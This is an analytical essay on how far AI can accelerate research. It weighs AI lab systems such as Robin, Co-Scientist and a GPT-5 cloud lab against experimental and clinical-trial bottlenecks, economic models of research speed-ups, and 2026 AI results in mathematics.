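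5. Update. The software compares the measurement with the target and suggests another mixture.

The robot did this six times, for 48 rounds each time, in a little more than 24 hours, or about five minutes per round. A large language model seemed to need fewer rounds than Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing the next experiment.

How long a closed loop takes depends mostly on how long each experiment takes. If each round takes five minutes, 48 rounds take four hours. If each round is a 20-hour reaction, they take 40 days, and if each were a 52-week trial in patients, they would take 48 years.

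### Robin and the ageing eye

On 19 May 2026 *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that propose experiments in biology. Both leave the laboratory work to people.

Robin comes from FutureHouse, an AI research laboratory in San Francisco. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin searched 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, with a laboratory test for each. The top-ranked idea was to help cells at the back of the eye swallow debris. Robin then searched about 400 more papers, listed 30 existing drugs that might do this, and ranked them by having a language model compare them in pairs.

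People tested the top five candidates on human eye cells. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, FutureHouse's announcement (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives the number tested as ten. A research compound called Y-27632 worked. Robin analysed the data and proposed more drugs, and people tested ten of those. The best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already used in Japan that blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632.

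Robin wrote only outlines of the experiments, so people had to work out the detailed protocols. They also grew the cells, added the drugs, ran the instruments and told Robin what kind of analysis to do. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, the debris they clear in a real eye, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the 2025 version of the paper, Robin's analysis showed ripasudil increasing swallowing 7.5-fold, but a human analysis of the same data showed a 1.75-fold increase. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, a later account, gives Robin's figure as 1.89-fold. Ripasudil's lead over Y-27632 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers used ripasudil at five times the concentration. Nobody has yet shown that ripasudil helps patients with this disease.

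One of the papers Robin found had already reported an experiment in which Y-27632 helped eye cells from human donors engulf more material, and Robin's idea came partly from that result. As with Swanson's fish oil, the new step was to connect the result to a treatment.

ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) reports that Robin analysed 551 papers in about 30 minutes, a task estimated to take 540 hours by hand. That is more than 1,000 times faster, assuming a person would spend about an hour on each paper, but the speedup applies only to reading. The cells still had to cover the bottom of their dish and then sit for seven more days before anyone could add a drug.

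A person reading 40 hours a week would need more than three months to read those papers. If the experiment takes eight days, Robin shortens the first round from about 100 days to eight, a roughly 13-fold reduction. Cutting the reading time only 200-fold would shorten the round by almost exactly as much, because the reading would still take under three hours. In practice the gain is probably smaller, since an expert would skip most of the papers.

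### Co-Scientist and leukaemia

Google's Co-Scientist uses several AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and rework the winners. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues tried it on three problems in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025).

The first was to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs, and cancer specialists picked five of its 30 top suggestions to test. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. This result is hard to judge without knowing how many drugs would have worked if the specialists had chosen without Co-Scientist.

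One of the three, binimetinib, worked at very low concentrations in three of the four leukaemia cell lines. But it had already shown limited benefit in a trial of leukaemia patients who had had many other treatments. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. Another, cerivastatin, is a cholesterol drug that its maker withdrew in 2001 after it caused fatal muscle damage.

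The researchers then asked for drugs that nobody had tested against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory. Specialists picked three from the list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It inhibited one leukaemia line at an eighteenth of the concentration needed for a non-leukaemia comparison line. But two other leukaemia lines needed about five and ten times as much as the comparison line. In a patient with leukaemia like either of those, the drug would probably harm healthy cells at doses too low to treat the disease.

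The second problem was liver fibrosis, the scarring of the liver. Specialists chose three of Co-Scientist's suggested targets, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells.

For the third, Co-Scientist had to explain how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. In two days it proposed that they attach to the tails of different viruses. A team at Imperial College London had found the same thing but not yet published it. This resembles the test Wolf suggested, of a discovery too recent for the model to have read about, but José Penadés, one of the team's leaders, told *New Scientist* that the pieces of the answer had already been published separately. Co-Scientist usefully put them together, but they came from years of laboratory work.

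### A model that improved a procedure over six rounds

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, automated most of the laboratory work as well. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. OpenAI describes a cloud laboratory as an automated wet lab that people run remotely through software. The researchers wanted to lower the cost of making a protein outside living cells, in a mixture of bacterial extract, DNA and various chemicals.

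The system tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The cost fell to $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent below the previous record of $698, and the yield per litre was 27 per cent higher. Each mixture generally had to react for 20 hours, so testing them one at a time would have taken more than 80 years.

Six rounds of 20 hours add up to only five days, so nearly all of the six months was spent on other things, such as preparing materials and running thousands of mixtures through a limited number of machines. Better automation could cut much of that time.

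It is unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols. Halfway through, people improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. The results then improved sharply.

The standard reaction also used less extract and DNA than the record recipe, and those two ingredients make up most of the cost. By a rough calculation, using less of them would alone have cut the cost to about $565 a gram if the yield had not fallen. That cut is about half of the total saving. GPT-5 may still have helped keep the yield from falling, since it chose the other ingredients.

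In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, attributes the result to running experiments around the clock and sharing data across many hypotheses at once, not to superior intelligence. The recipe has limits. When the researchers used one of the best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, only six appeared in large enough amounts to see on a standard gel.

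### Why few people at the bench see the benefit

The Pistoia Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes collaboration in the life sciences, polled people at its London conference in April 2026. According to its *London 2026 Conference Press Release* (2026), 54 per cent said that teams handling regulatory submissions and reports benefited most from AI. Another 21 per cent named research analysis, 13 per cent the automation of workflows and experiments, and 1 per cent the wet lab.

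The 1 per cent figure probably exaggerates the problem. Judging by the percentages, people could probably choose only one answer, so someone who saw some value in the wet lab but more in paperwork would have chosen paperwork. The poll also had a separate option for automated experiments. Even so, AI seems to help these companies much more with documents than with lab work.

Benchling, which sells laboratory software, surveyed people at large and small biopharma companies. Digitalisation World's *Benchling report reveals diverging AI strategies between large and small biopharma* says that 14 per cent of respondents at large companies and 3 per cent at small ones felt ready for continuous feedback between AI and experiments.

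One likely reason is that many experiments are one-offs. If it takes 100 hours to program and debug a robot for a procedure, and the robot then saves two hours per run, it has to run the procedure 50 times to make up for the setup time. Ginkgo's system ran more than 580 plates of essentially the same procedure, but a biologist who needs to do something three times will do it by hand.

AI could make the programming much quicker. Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026), in *From Prompts to Protocols*, report that their AI agent wrote a working protocol at the first attempt 97 per cent of the time. But the laboratories were simulated, and a simulation includes spills and clogs only if somebody programs them in. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) warns that automation of real experiments rarely works first time, because samples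 get lost and reactions work less well than expected.

Book knowledge is not enough either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a study of AI agents operating a type of microscope, in which agents that answered questions about the subject well were not reliably competent in the laboratory. Both problems look solvable with better AI and robots, though probably one kind of experiment at a time.

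### From a target to an approved drug

Even a perfect laboratory would produce only a candidate drug, which then has to go through trials. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published estimates for each stage of development. The estimates are old, and the costs are in 2008 dollars, but they show where the time and money go. The last column is a rough judgement of what takes the time at each stage.

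| Stage | Years | Cost per candidate | Share that pass | What takes the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1 | $1 million | 80% | Thinking and quick tests |
| Choose the most promising types | 1.5 | $2.5 million | 75% | Thinking and quick tests |
| Improve the molecule | 2 | $10 million | 85% | Thinking, and making new versions |
| Safety tests in animals | 1 | $5 million | 69% | Mostly waiting |
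| Phase 1: safety in a few people | 1.5 | $15 million | 54% | Mostly waiting |
| Phase 2: first signs that it works | 2.5 | $40 million | 34% | Mostly waiting |
| Phase 3: large trials | 2.5 | $150 million | 70% | Mostly waiting |
| Review by regulators | 1.5 | $40 million | 91% | Reading and waiting |

The stages take 13.5 years in total, including 4.5 years for the first three. Multiplying the last four pass rates gives about 12 per cent, so roughly one in nine drugs that enter human trials reaches patients. Including the failures, each approved drug cost about $870 million, or $1.8 billion counting the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

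Suppose discovery takes five years and everything after it takes seven. If AI cuts discovery to one year, the total falls from 12 years to eight. Discovery is then five times as fast, but the whole process is only 1.5 times as fast. If discovery took no time, the total would still be seven years.

Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, expects a similar improvement. Realtid's *Novartis vd* reports his view that within a decade AI could cut average development time from 12 years to eight. He thinks it could save up to two of the roughly four years companies spend before human trials, so the rest of the saving would have to come from later stages. He also hopes that the share of drugs that succeed after entering human trials will rise from 8 to 12 per cent. He doubts that AI will cure cancer within five to ten years, because models have much less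 to learn from in biology than in programming. He estimates that researchers understand only about 5 per cent of what happens in the body, though nobody could measure that percentage.

Early research seems to be getting faster. Tradingcenter.it's *Novartis indica ricerca più rapida con l'IA*, citing Reuters, reports that Novartis now takes 18 to 24 months to get from starting a project to choosing a drug candidate, down from three years. In a Boston Consulting Group study cited by ITIF, five of 15 AI-assisted drugs reached human trials in under four years, and the other ten took four years or more. The historical average is five to six years.

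### AI-designed drugs in trials

Rentosertib, the drug for lung fibrosis, has so far followed the pattern of the worked example. Insilico began the project in 2019. If the main phase 3 data arrive in October 2029 as planned, the project will have taken about ten years to reach that point. Based on Insilico's figure for traditional methods, AI saved 1 to 2.5 years.

The drug's phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, included 71 patients in China who took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Its main purpose was to check safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. That volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

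This is encouraging but weak evidence. The margins of error were nearly 90 millilitres either way for the highest dose and more than 95 for the placebo. By a rough calculation from those margins, a useless drug would produce a gap at least that big, in either direction, about one time in 15. The trial also compared three doses, which made it more likely that at least one would look effective by chance. A larger and longer trial is the obvious way to find out whether the drug works.

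The phase 3 trial opened nearly two years after those results were announced in November 2024. The delay presumably had more to do with money, manufacturing and regulators than with how fast lungs scar, so some of it was probably avoidable.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, got through phase 3 earlier. The software company Schrödinger and its partner Nimbus designed it using physics simulations and machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends partly on how the term is defined. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that the drug had succeeded in two phase 3 trials and that the company planned to apply for approval. Researchers measured the main results after 16 weeks, because skin improves visibly within that time.

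Other AI-assisted drugs have failed. In 2023 BenevolentAI's eczema treatment did no better than a placebo in a phase 2 trial. In 2025 the company Recursion dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up did not confirm promising early signs.

Jayatunga and colleagues counted the results of clinical trials of AI-discovered drugs up to 2023. Of the 24 drugs that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded, which is about the usual rate. The samples are small, but AI seems to have already been good at designing safe molecules with drug-like properties, and not clearly better than other methods at choosing targets that matter for the disease.

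### Scannell's argument for better test models

Cheaper discovery may not produce many more drugs. In 2012 Jack Scannell, who studies productivity in drug research, and his colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same period, making and testing compounds had become many times cheaper.

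In a 2016 paper, Scannell and Jim Bosley argued that the quality of tests matters far more than their number. Before human trials, companies choose drugs by how well they work in a model of the disease, such as a dish of cells or a mouse. The model's predictive validity is the correlation between how well drugs work in the model and how well they work in people. Scannell and Bosley calculated that raising this correlation by 0.1 can be worth as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds.

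A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the true quality of compounds follows a bell curve, and a company picks the compound with the best test score. On average, that compound's true quality is the correlation between test score and true quality, multiplied by how far its score lies above the mean. With 1,000 compounds, the top score is typically 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. With 10,000, it is only 3.85, because scores get rarer very quickly as they get higher.

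| Compounds tested | Correlation with results in people | Average true quality of the winner (standard deviations above the mean) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 2.27 |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore helps slightly more than testing ten times as many compounds. To match a test with a correlation of 0.7, the company would have to run the original test on about 200 times as many compounds.

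The experiments described above have the same weakness, which faster robots would not fix. Robin's researchers measured how well cells swallowed beads, which may not predict how well an eye clears its own debris. In the GPT-5 study, robots screened mixtures in tiny wells, but the record low cost came from follow-up tests that people did by hand in larger tubes. Of the six best recipes, the cheapest in the tubes had the lowest yield in the wells.

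Scannell's argument mostly supports people who expect a lot from intelligence, because designing a better model of a disease takes insight into which features of the human body matter. A good model would let fewer useless drugs into trials. By Paul's figures, if 50 per cent of drugs passed phase 2 instead of 34 per cent, companies would need to start human trials of about six drugs per approval rather than nine. That would save money and spare patients from trials of drugs that don't work, but each successful drug would still take as long to test.

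The trials themselves could be shortened only if regulators trusted the prediction enough to ask for less evidence from patients. Flash.gr's *Η Novartis καταρρίπτει την αισιοδοξία της Anthropic* reports that Narasimhan sees this as the way AI could speed up drug development enormously.

But earning that trust requires data from people. With 20 drugs whose effects in people are already known, a measured correlation of 0.5 could easily reflect a true one anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8. Reliably telling a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.5 would take nearly 400 such drugs, and most diseases have far fewer. An AI could learn more from old trials, including failed ones that companies never published, and knowledge of mechanisms would help too.

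### Changing the rules for trials

Some of the waiting comes from rules and organisation rather than biology. In Australia, companies can start many early trials once an ethics committee approves them, without a full review by the national regulator. Supporters of reform want other countries to do the same. They also want simpler paperwork, faster enrolment and less time between phases.

Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it that December. Vaccines had usually taken many years to develop. The design was quick partly because researchers had spent years studying related viruses, but most of the time saved came from overlapping the trial phases and manufacturing doses before the results were in.

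Britain's RECOVERY trial was similarly fast. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020, and by mid-June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The organisers kept the procedures simple enough for busy hospitals to follow.

These examples make a strong case for reform, but the trials measured outcomes that appeared quickly. RECOVERY counted deaths within 28 days, and the vaccine trials needed people to catch a virus that was spreading fast. Chronic diseases and ageing progress much more slowly, and rule changes can't speed them up.

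Enrolling more people can sometimes shorten a trial. Suppose a trial needs 400 deaths to give a clear answer, and 2 per cent of the participants die each year. The trial could follow 10,000 people for two years or 20,000 for one. But if the drug's benefit appears only after two years of treatment, a one-year trial will miss it however many people take part.

Regulators could also approve drugs on the basis of early signs, but this can expose patients to harmful drugs, as it did with the heart drugs that raised deaths. A compromise is to approve a drug provisionally and keep following the patients. People then get the drug sooner, but it takes just as long to learn whether it works.

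Ageing is the hardest case. The planned TAME trial would test whether metformin, an old diabetes drug, delays the diseases of old age. It would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years, mainly measuring how soon they die or develop a new disease such as cancer or heart disease. A trial that measured only deaths would take even longer.

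## Economic models of research and the record of 2026

In the earlier example of drug development, even instant discovery would speed up the whole project only 1.7-fold. Economists have applied similar arithmetic to whole fields of research. Their models estimate how much faster progress would be if thinking became nearly free but experiments did not, though they can't show whether a particular question needs an experiment. The estimated speedup ranges from less than twofold to unlimited, and depends heavily on one number that nobody has measured well.

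### Research as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the data. No task can fully replace another, so a team with brilliant analysts and no measurements gets nowhere. In this model, AI's effect depends on three things:

- The share of tasks AI performs. Machines already do some research tasks, and AI can take over more of them from people.
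- Its productivity at those tasks, meaning how much it gets done for a given cost.
- The bottleneck parameter, θ (theta), which determines how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

If r₁ to rₙ are the amounts of work a team gets done on n equally important tasks, the rate of progress is proportional to:

((r₁^θ + r₂^θ + … + rₙ^θ) ÷ n)^(1/θ)

When θ is 1, the formula is an ordinary average, and enough work on one task can make up for neglecting the others. As θ falls, the slowest tasks matter more. At θ = −1, the formula behaves like a project whose tasks must be done one after another. If two tasks take a month each, making one instant only shortens the project from two months to one.

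The "machines" in the model include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. About a third of research spending in rich countries goes to things other than labour, so Jones takes one third as the machine share. If all of these machines became infinitely productive, progress would speed up 2.25-fold at θ = −1. Machine tasks would no longer hold up the project, making it 1.5 times as fast. They would also cost nothing, so the team could spend 1.5 times as much on everything else, making the project 1.5 times as fast again.

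At θ = −1, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/u², where u is the share of the original budget spent on tasks AI still can't improve.

| What becomes infinitely productive | u | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44-fold |
| All machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25-fold |
| All machine tasks, and AI takes over 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4-fold |
| All machine tasks, and AI takes over 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225-fold |
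| Half of the machine tasks, and AI takes over 90% of human tasks | 7/30 | 18-fold |

The first four rows are Jones's examples, and the last applies the same formula to a case Jones doesn't work out. The 4-fold and 225-fold figures assume that every telescope and centrifuge improves without limit, along with the AI. If half the machine spending goes to equipment and materials that don't improve, the 225-fold speed-up falls to about 18-fold.

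Amodei's guess that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years implies roughly a tenfold speed-up. At θ = −1, this would require unlimited AI to take over about 53 per cent of human research tasks if all instruments also improved without limit, or about 78 per cent if half of the machine tasks stayed as they are. By this reckoning, his forecast is possible only if AI can do most of the work, not just the clever parts.

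Even the lower figures may overstate the speed-up in calendar time, because Jones measures progress per dollar and assumes that extra money speeds up the remaining tasks. More technicians and machines can't make a 52-week trial finish in 35 weeks. If the remaining tasks can't be sped up, only the first of the two gains is left, and the 2.25-fold speed-up becomes 1.5-fold. The team could still use the money it saved to run more projects at the same time.

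The evidence for θ = −1 is limited. It comes mainly from an earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, whose typical estimate across hundreds of fields was about −1. But they estimated it from differences in the people on each team, and a team with one weak member may not behave like a laboratory that is short of microscopes. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a regression calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. This is good evidence that bottlenecks exist, but it doesn't show exactly how strong they are.

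The speed-up depends heavily on the exact value of θ. It equals 1/u raised to the power 1 + 1/|θ|, so at θ = −0.5 it is the cube of 1/u rather than the square. The 2.25-fold example then becomes about 3.4-fold, and the 225-fold example 3,375-fold.

Nobody knows what share of tasks AI can do in most fields. Jones suggests measuring this with tests such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 small tasks. In the 2025 results Jones cites, the best AI system scored 21 per cent. Today's systems would presumably do much better, but a similar test for cell biology would have to include laboratory work.

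### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much faster progress. They begin with a formula that counts only research effort, in which technology grows at a rate proportional to S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4, where S is research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent of 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, so doubling their number raises the pace by only about 68 per cent. Dividing by A^2.4 accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

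Research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold for technology to advance ten times as fast, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40 per cent a year, or about 29-fold over ten years, to keep up with the increasing difficulty. The total increase is about 620-fold, which MacAskill and Moorhouse round up to 1,000. They then assume that physical experiments and equipment raise the requirement another tenfold, to 10,000.

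They think AI could easily supply that much. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, then grows fivefold a year for ten years, or about ten million-fold in total. (They later give ten billion for what seems to be the same scenario.) Even the lower figure is a thousand times the increase they say is needed to fit a century of progress into a decade.

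They give several reasons why the need for experiments would not prevent this. Fast-moving fields could raise the average enough for a century's worth of progress overall, even if medicine and particle physics made none. Researchers could reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Where experiments were still necessary, AI systems could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choose and design the best ones. People would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories, and eventually robots to run them.

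These are sensible reasons, and the pooled tests described earlier show that good design can sometimes cut a thousand experiments to ten. But none of them leads to a factor of ten in particular. The closest thing to a derivation is in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which splits research effort into cognitive labour, C, and physical labour and equipment, P:

effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

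The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of research spending. According to the footnote, if P does not grow, the initial jump in C has to be about 3.7 times larger than before, and C must then grow about 43 per cent faster. Over the whole decade, the 620-fold requirement becomes 620^(1/0.7), or just under 10,000-fold. The allowance follows from the formula, so its accuracy depends on whether the formula is right.

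Economists call this form Cobb–Douglas. It is the θ = 0 case of Jones's formula, and it sets no limit on how much research can grow as thinkers are added. Ten million times as many thinkers with the same equipment would do about 80,000 times as much research. With the same shares and θ = −1, adding thinkers without adding equipment could raise research effort at most 3.3-fold. A 620-fold increase would then require nearly 200 times as much equipment and physical labour, however much thinking AI did. Achieving that increase without more equipment would require θ to be above about −0.19.

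MacAskill and Moorhouse also report a less favourable model that the economist Philip Trammell suggested to them. In this model, AI researchers first take on the work that is easiest to do in parallel. Each further doubling of effort adds the same amount to the pace of progress, so a ten million-fold increase in effort makes progress about 13 times as fast as today. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear" on these assumptions, especially since the model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

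In Trammell's model, progress also reaches 13 times today's pace only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold every year, the pace rises in a straight line and averages about seven times today's. The decade would still bring around 70 years of progress at today's pace.

The argument that fast fields can make up for slow ones depends on what people want from progress. For someone with lung fibrosis, a century of progress in computer science is a poor substitute for a drug. Jones makes a related objection, that economic growth and long life each depend on many kinds of progress at once. Curing heart disease extends life by a limited amount if cancer and dementia remain, so slow fields may hold back overall progress much more than a simple average suggests.

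### When the experiments run on computers

AI companies face a version of this problem in their own research. An AI system can suggest a better training algorithm, but testing it usually requires training a model with it, which takes computing power. This matters for forecasts of how capable AI will become, because some people expect AI systems to improve AI software faster and faster without new hardware. They call this a software intelligence explosion.

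Tom Davidson examines the objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He uses a formula like Jones's with two inputs, cognitive labour L and computing power K, and gives them equal shares:

pace of progress = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ (rho) plays the same role as θ. If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, the pace approaches a ceiling of 2^(1/|ρ|). At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 2⁵, or about 30 times today's pace, no matter how many or how clever the AI researchers are. It is about 6 times at ρ = −0.4 and 2 times at ρ = −1, while at ρ = 0 there is no ceiling. These ceilings are lower than Jones's would be for the same shares, because Jones lets a team buy more equipment with what it saves on thinking, whereas Davidson holds computing power fixed.

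According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ in other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling for AI research between about 2 and 100. He doubts that these estimates apply, because they typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas AI could change it by a factor of many thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In the long run, people also reorganise their work around whatever is plentiful, which weakens bottlenecks, and very fast AI researchers might do this in days.

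His most specific objection is that the scarce input is experiments, not computing power itself. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same computers. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. Davidson replies that these have become rarer over the past ten years, because the largest models have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power, yet algorithms have kept improving.

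A commenter on Davidson's post makes what may be the strongest objection to the formula itself. The formula treats both inputs alike, so it also caps the benefit of extra computing power. Suppose an AI company had its present staff but only one person with an abacus to do all its computing. At ρ = −0.4, the formula implies that even modern chips could speed up the company's research only about sixfold, which is absurd. The formula may work for small changes around the present and still fail for the enormous changes that both sides want to forecast. Jones's results for infinitely productive machines have the same weakness.

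Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that its exact value in this range hardly matters at first. This seems to understate the difference, because with a thousand times as much cognitive labour, the formula gives a 32-fold speed-up at ρ = 0 but only about a 10-fold one at ρ = −0.2. He puts the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40 per cent, defining such an explosion as software progress within a year, on the same hardware, equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training computation.

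Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI think existing data can't settle how far thought can replace experiment in AI research, and they want researchers to run experiments on the research process itself. A company could randomly give some of its researchers more computing power than others and see how much more they discover. It could also test whether algorithms that do well in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, computing power is less of a bottleneck, because small runs need little of it. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that checking this at the largest scale would take an enormous amount of computing power.

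Davidson's best argument doesn't apply well to biology. A better algorithm can make the next computer experiment cheaper within days, but lungs don't scar any faster when biologists have a better theory of scarring. Biologists do sometimes make their experiments much cheaper, as with DNA sequencing, but usually by developing new instruments.

### Weak links in the whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) apply the same reasoning to the American economy. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and assume that these are even more restrictive than at θ = −1. Their value would be about −2.3 in Benjamin Jones's notation.

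They first consider an extreme case in which everything that software does becomes infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the economy, and total output would rise by only about 1 per cent. They take all the thinking work that people could do remotely on a computer to be a third of the economy. If that work also became infinitely productive, output would rise by a little under a fifth. These gains are one-off and exclude any effect on research.

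Their full model does include research, so automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from about 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth can become explosive, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks.

Jones and Tonetti have some good evidence for weak links. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent, as we would expect if computers need other things to be useful. Their forecasts are much less certain. They asked ChatGPT to estimate how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past. With that estimate, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of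 people. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the minimum would be 0.1 points. They label the March 2026 draft preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises the model for leaving out most of what is new about AI. In the model, every new idea improves all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real inventors have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding everyone else up. The model also doesn't let AI improve itself separately from the rest of the economy, or let companies add digital workers where human labour is scarce. Coey admits that these extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

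The point about aiming effort at bottlenecks is the most relevant to laboratory science, and it resembles Amodei's argument that intelligence can find ways around its limits. But this works only if the bottleneck can be reduced. Researchers can speed up slow enrolment in a trial, for example, but they can't shorten a year of treatment.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives a different example of a weak link. Computers calculate very quickly, but people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. Systems such as Robin and Co-Scientist are already strengthening this link by proposing and ranking hypotheses.

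### Mathematics in 2026

People who disagree about the size of the speed-up mostly agree about where it should be largest. Benjamin Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics. MacAskill and Moorhouse rank the fields in roughly the same order. A first check of this ranking became possible in 2026.

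In December 2026 djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, published *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a study of the 100 open mathematical problems that papers mention most often. During a wave of AI results in the previous six months, 32 of them had been resolved, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. That is a rate of 64 a year, up from an average of at most about 0.9 and a single-year record of four. By this measure, mathematics sped up at least 70-fold over the earlier average and 16-fold over the best earlier year.

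Much of the wave came from a single release. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI announced solutions to at least 372 of the about 4,000 problems its agents had tried, or roughly one in eleven. The average solution used as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the release covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in one ranking, and that most of the solutions came from a single prompt.

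AI has also sped up routine mathematical work. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician in London, spent a day with an AI model on such work that would previously have taken him weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026).

This fits the prediction very well, but 70-fold probably overstates how much faster mathematics as a whole is advancing. Famous problems had been piling up for decades, and a new method can clear that backlog only once. AI companies also chose to work on famous problems, partly because solving them is good publicity. Many mathematicians want new techniques and understanding more than answers. Hindustan Times reports that 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, warned in an open letter that using open problems to test AI models could close off lines of inquiry without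 producing new techniques or understanding.

A solved problem does not necessarily lead to new technology. One of OpenAI's results is a method for multiplying very large grids of numbers in fewer steps, and AI systems spend much of their time on such multiplications. But nobody has yet found a case in which the method is faster in practice, according to a summary that thezvi quotes.

The result is also a weak test of Jones's formula, as opposed to its general prediction. At θ = −1, a 70-fold speed-up implies that about 12 per cent of the original work still holds mathematicians back. Nobody measured that share beforehand, so 5 per cent or 30 per cent would also have seemed reasonable.

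### Laboratory science in the same year

There seems to be no similar count of solved problems for any laboratory science. The best figures are for stages of drug development. Novartis, for example, now chooses a drug candidate 1.5 to 2 times as fast as before. That speedup is far smaller than 70-fold, but the comparison is rough because one figure is a company's average time per project and the other is a count of famous problems.

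A single year is also too short to judge slow fields. If an AI system had identified a good drug target in June 2026, a drug based on it could not have finished its trials by December. Laboratory science would have looked slow in 2026 even if AI had already doubled the rate at which good ideas entered development. Counting the candidates that enter human trials each year, and later the share that succeed, would reveal such an increase sooner than counting approvals.

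AlphaFold is an exception to the pattern because it replaced much of the laboratory work of finding protein shapes with calculation. The share of a field's work that consists of thinking can therefore rise suddenly if someone finds that existing data are enough to answer a large class of questions. Anyone applying Jones's model to structural biology in 2017 would probably have counted most of the work on protein shapes as experiment, and so would have predicted far too small a speed-up.

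### Thinking or checking

People can also check answers faster in mathematics than in laboratory science. A computer can check every step of a proof almost at once if the proof is written in a suitable formal language. This speed may explain the results of 2026 better than the absence of laboratories does.

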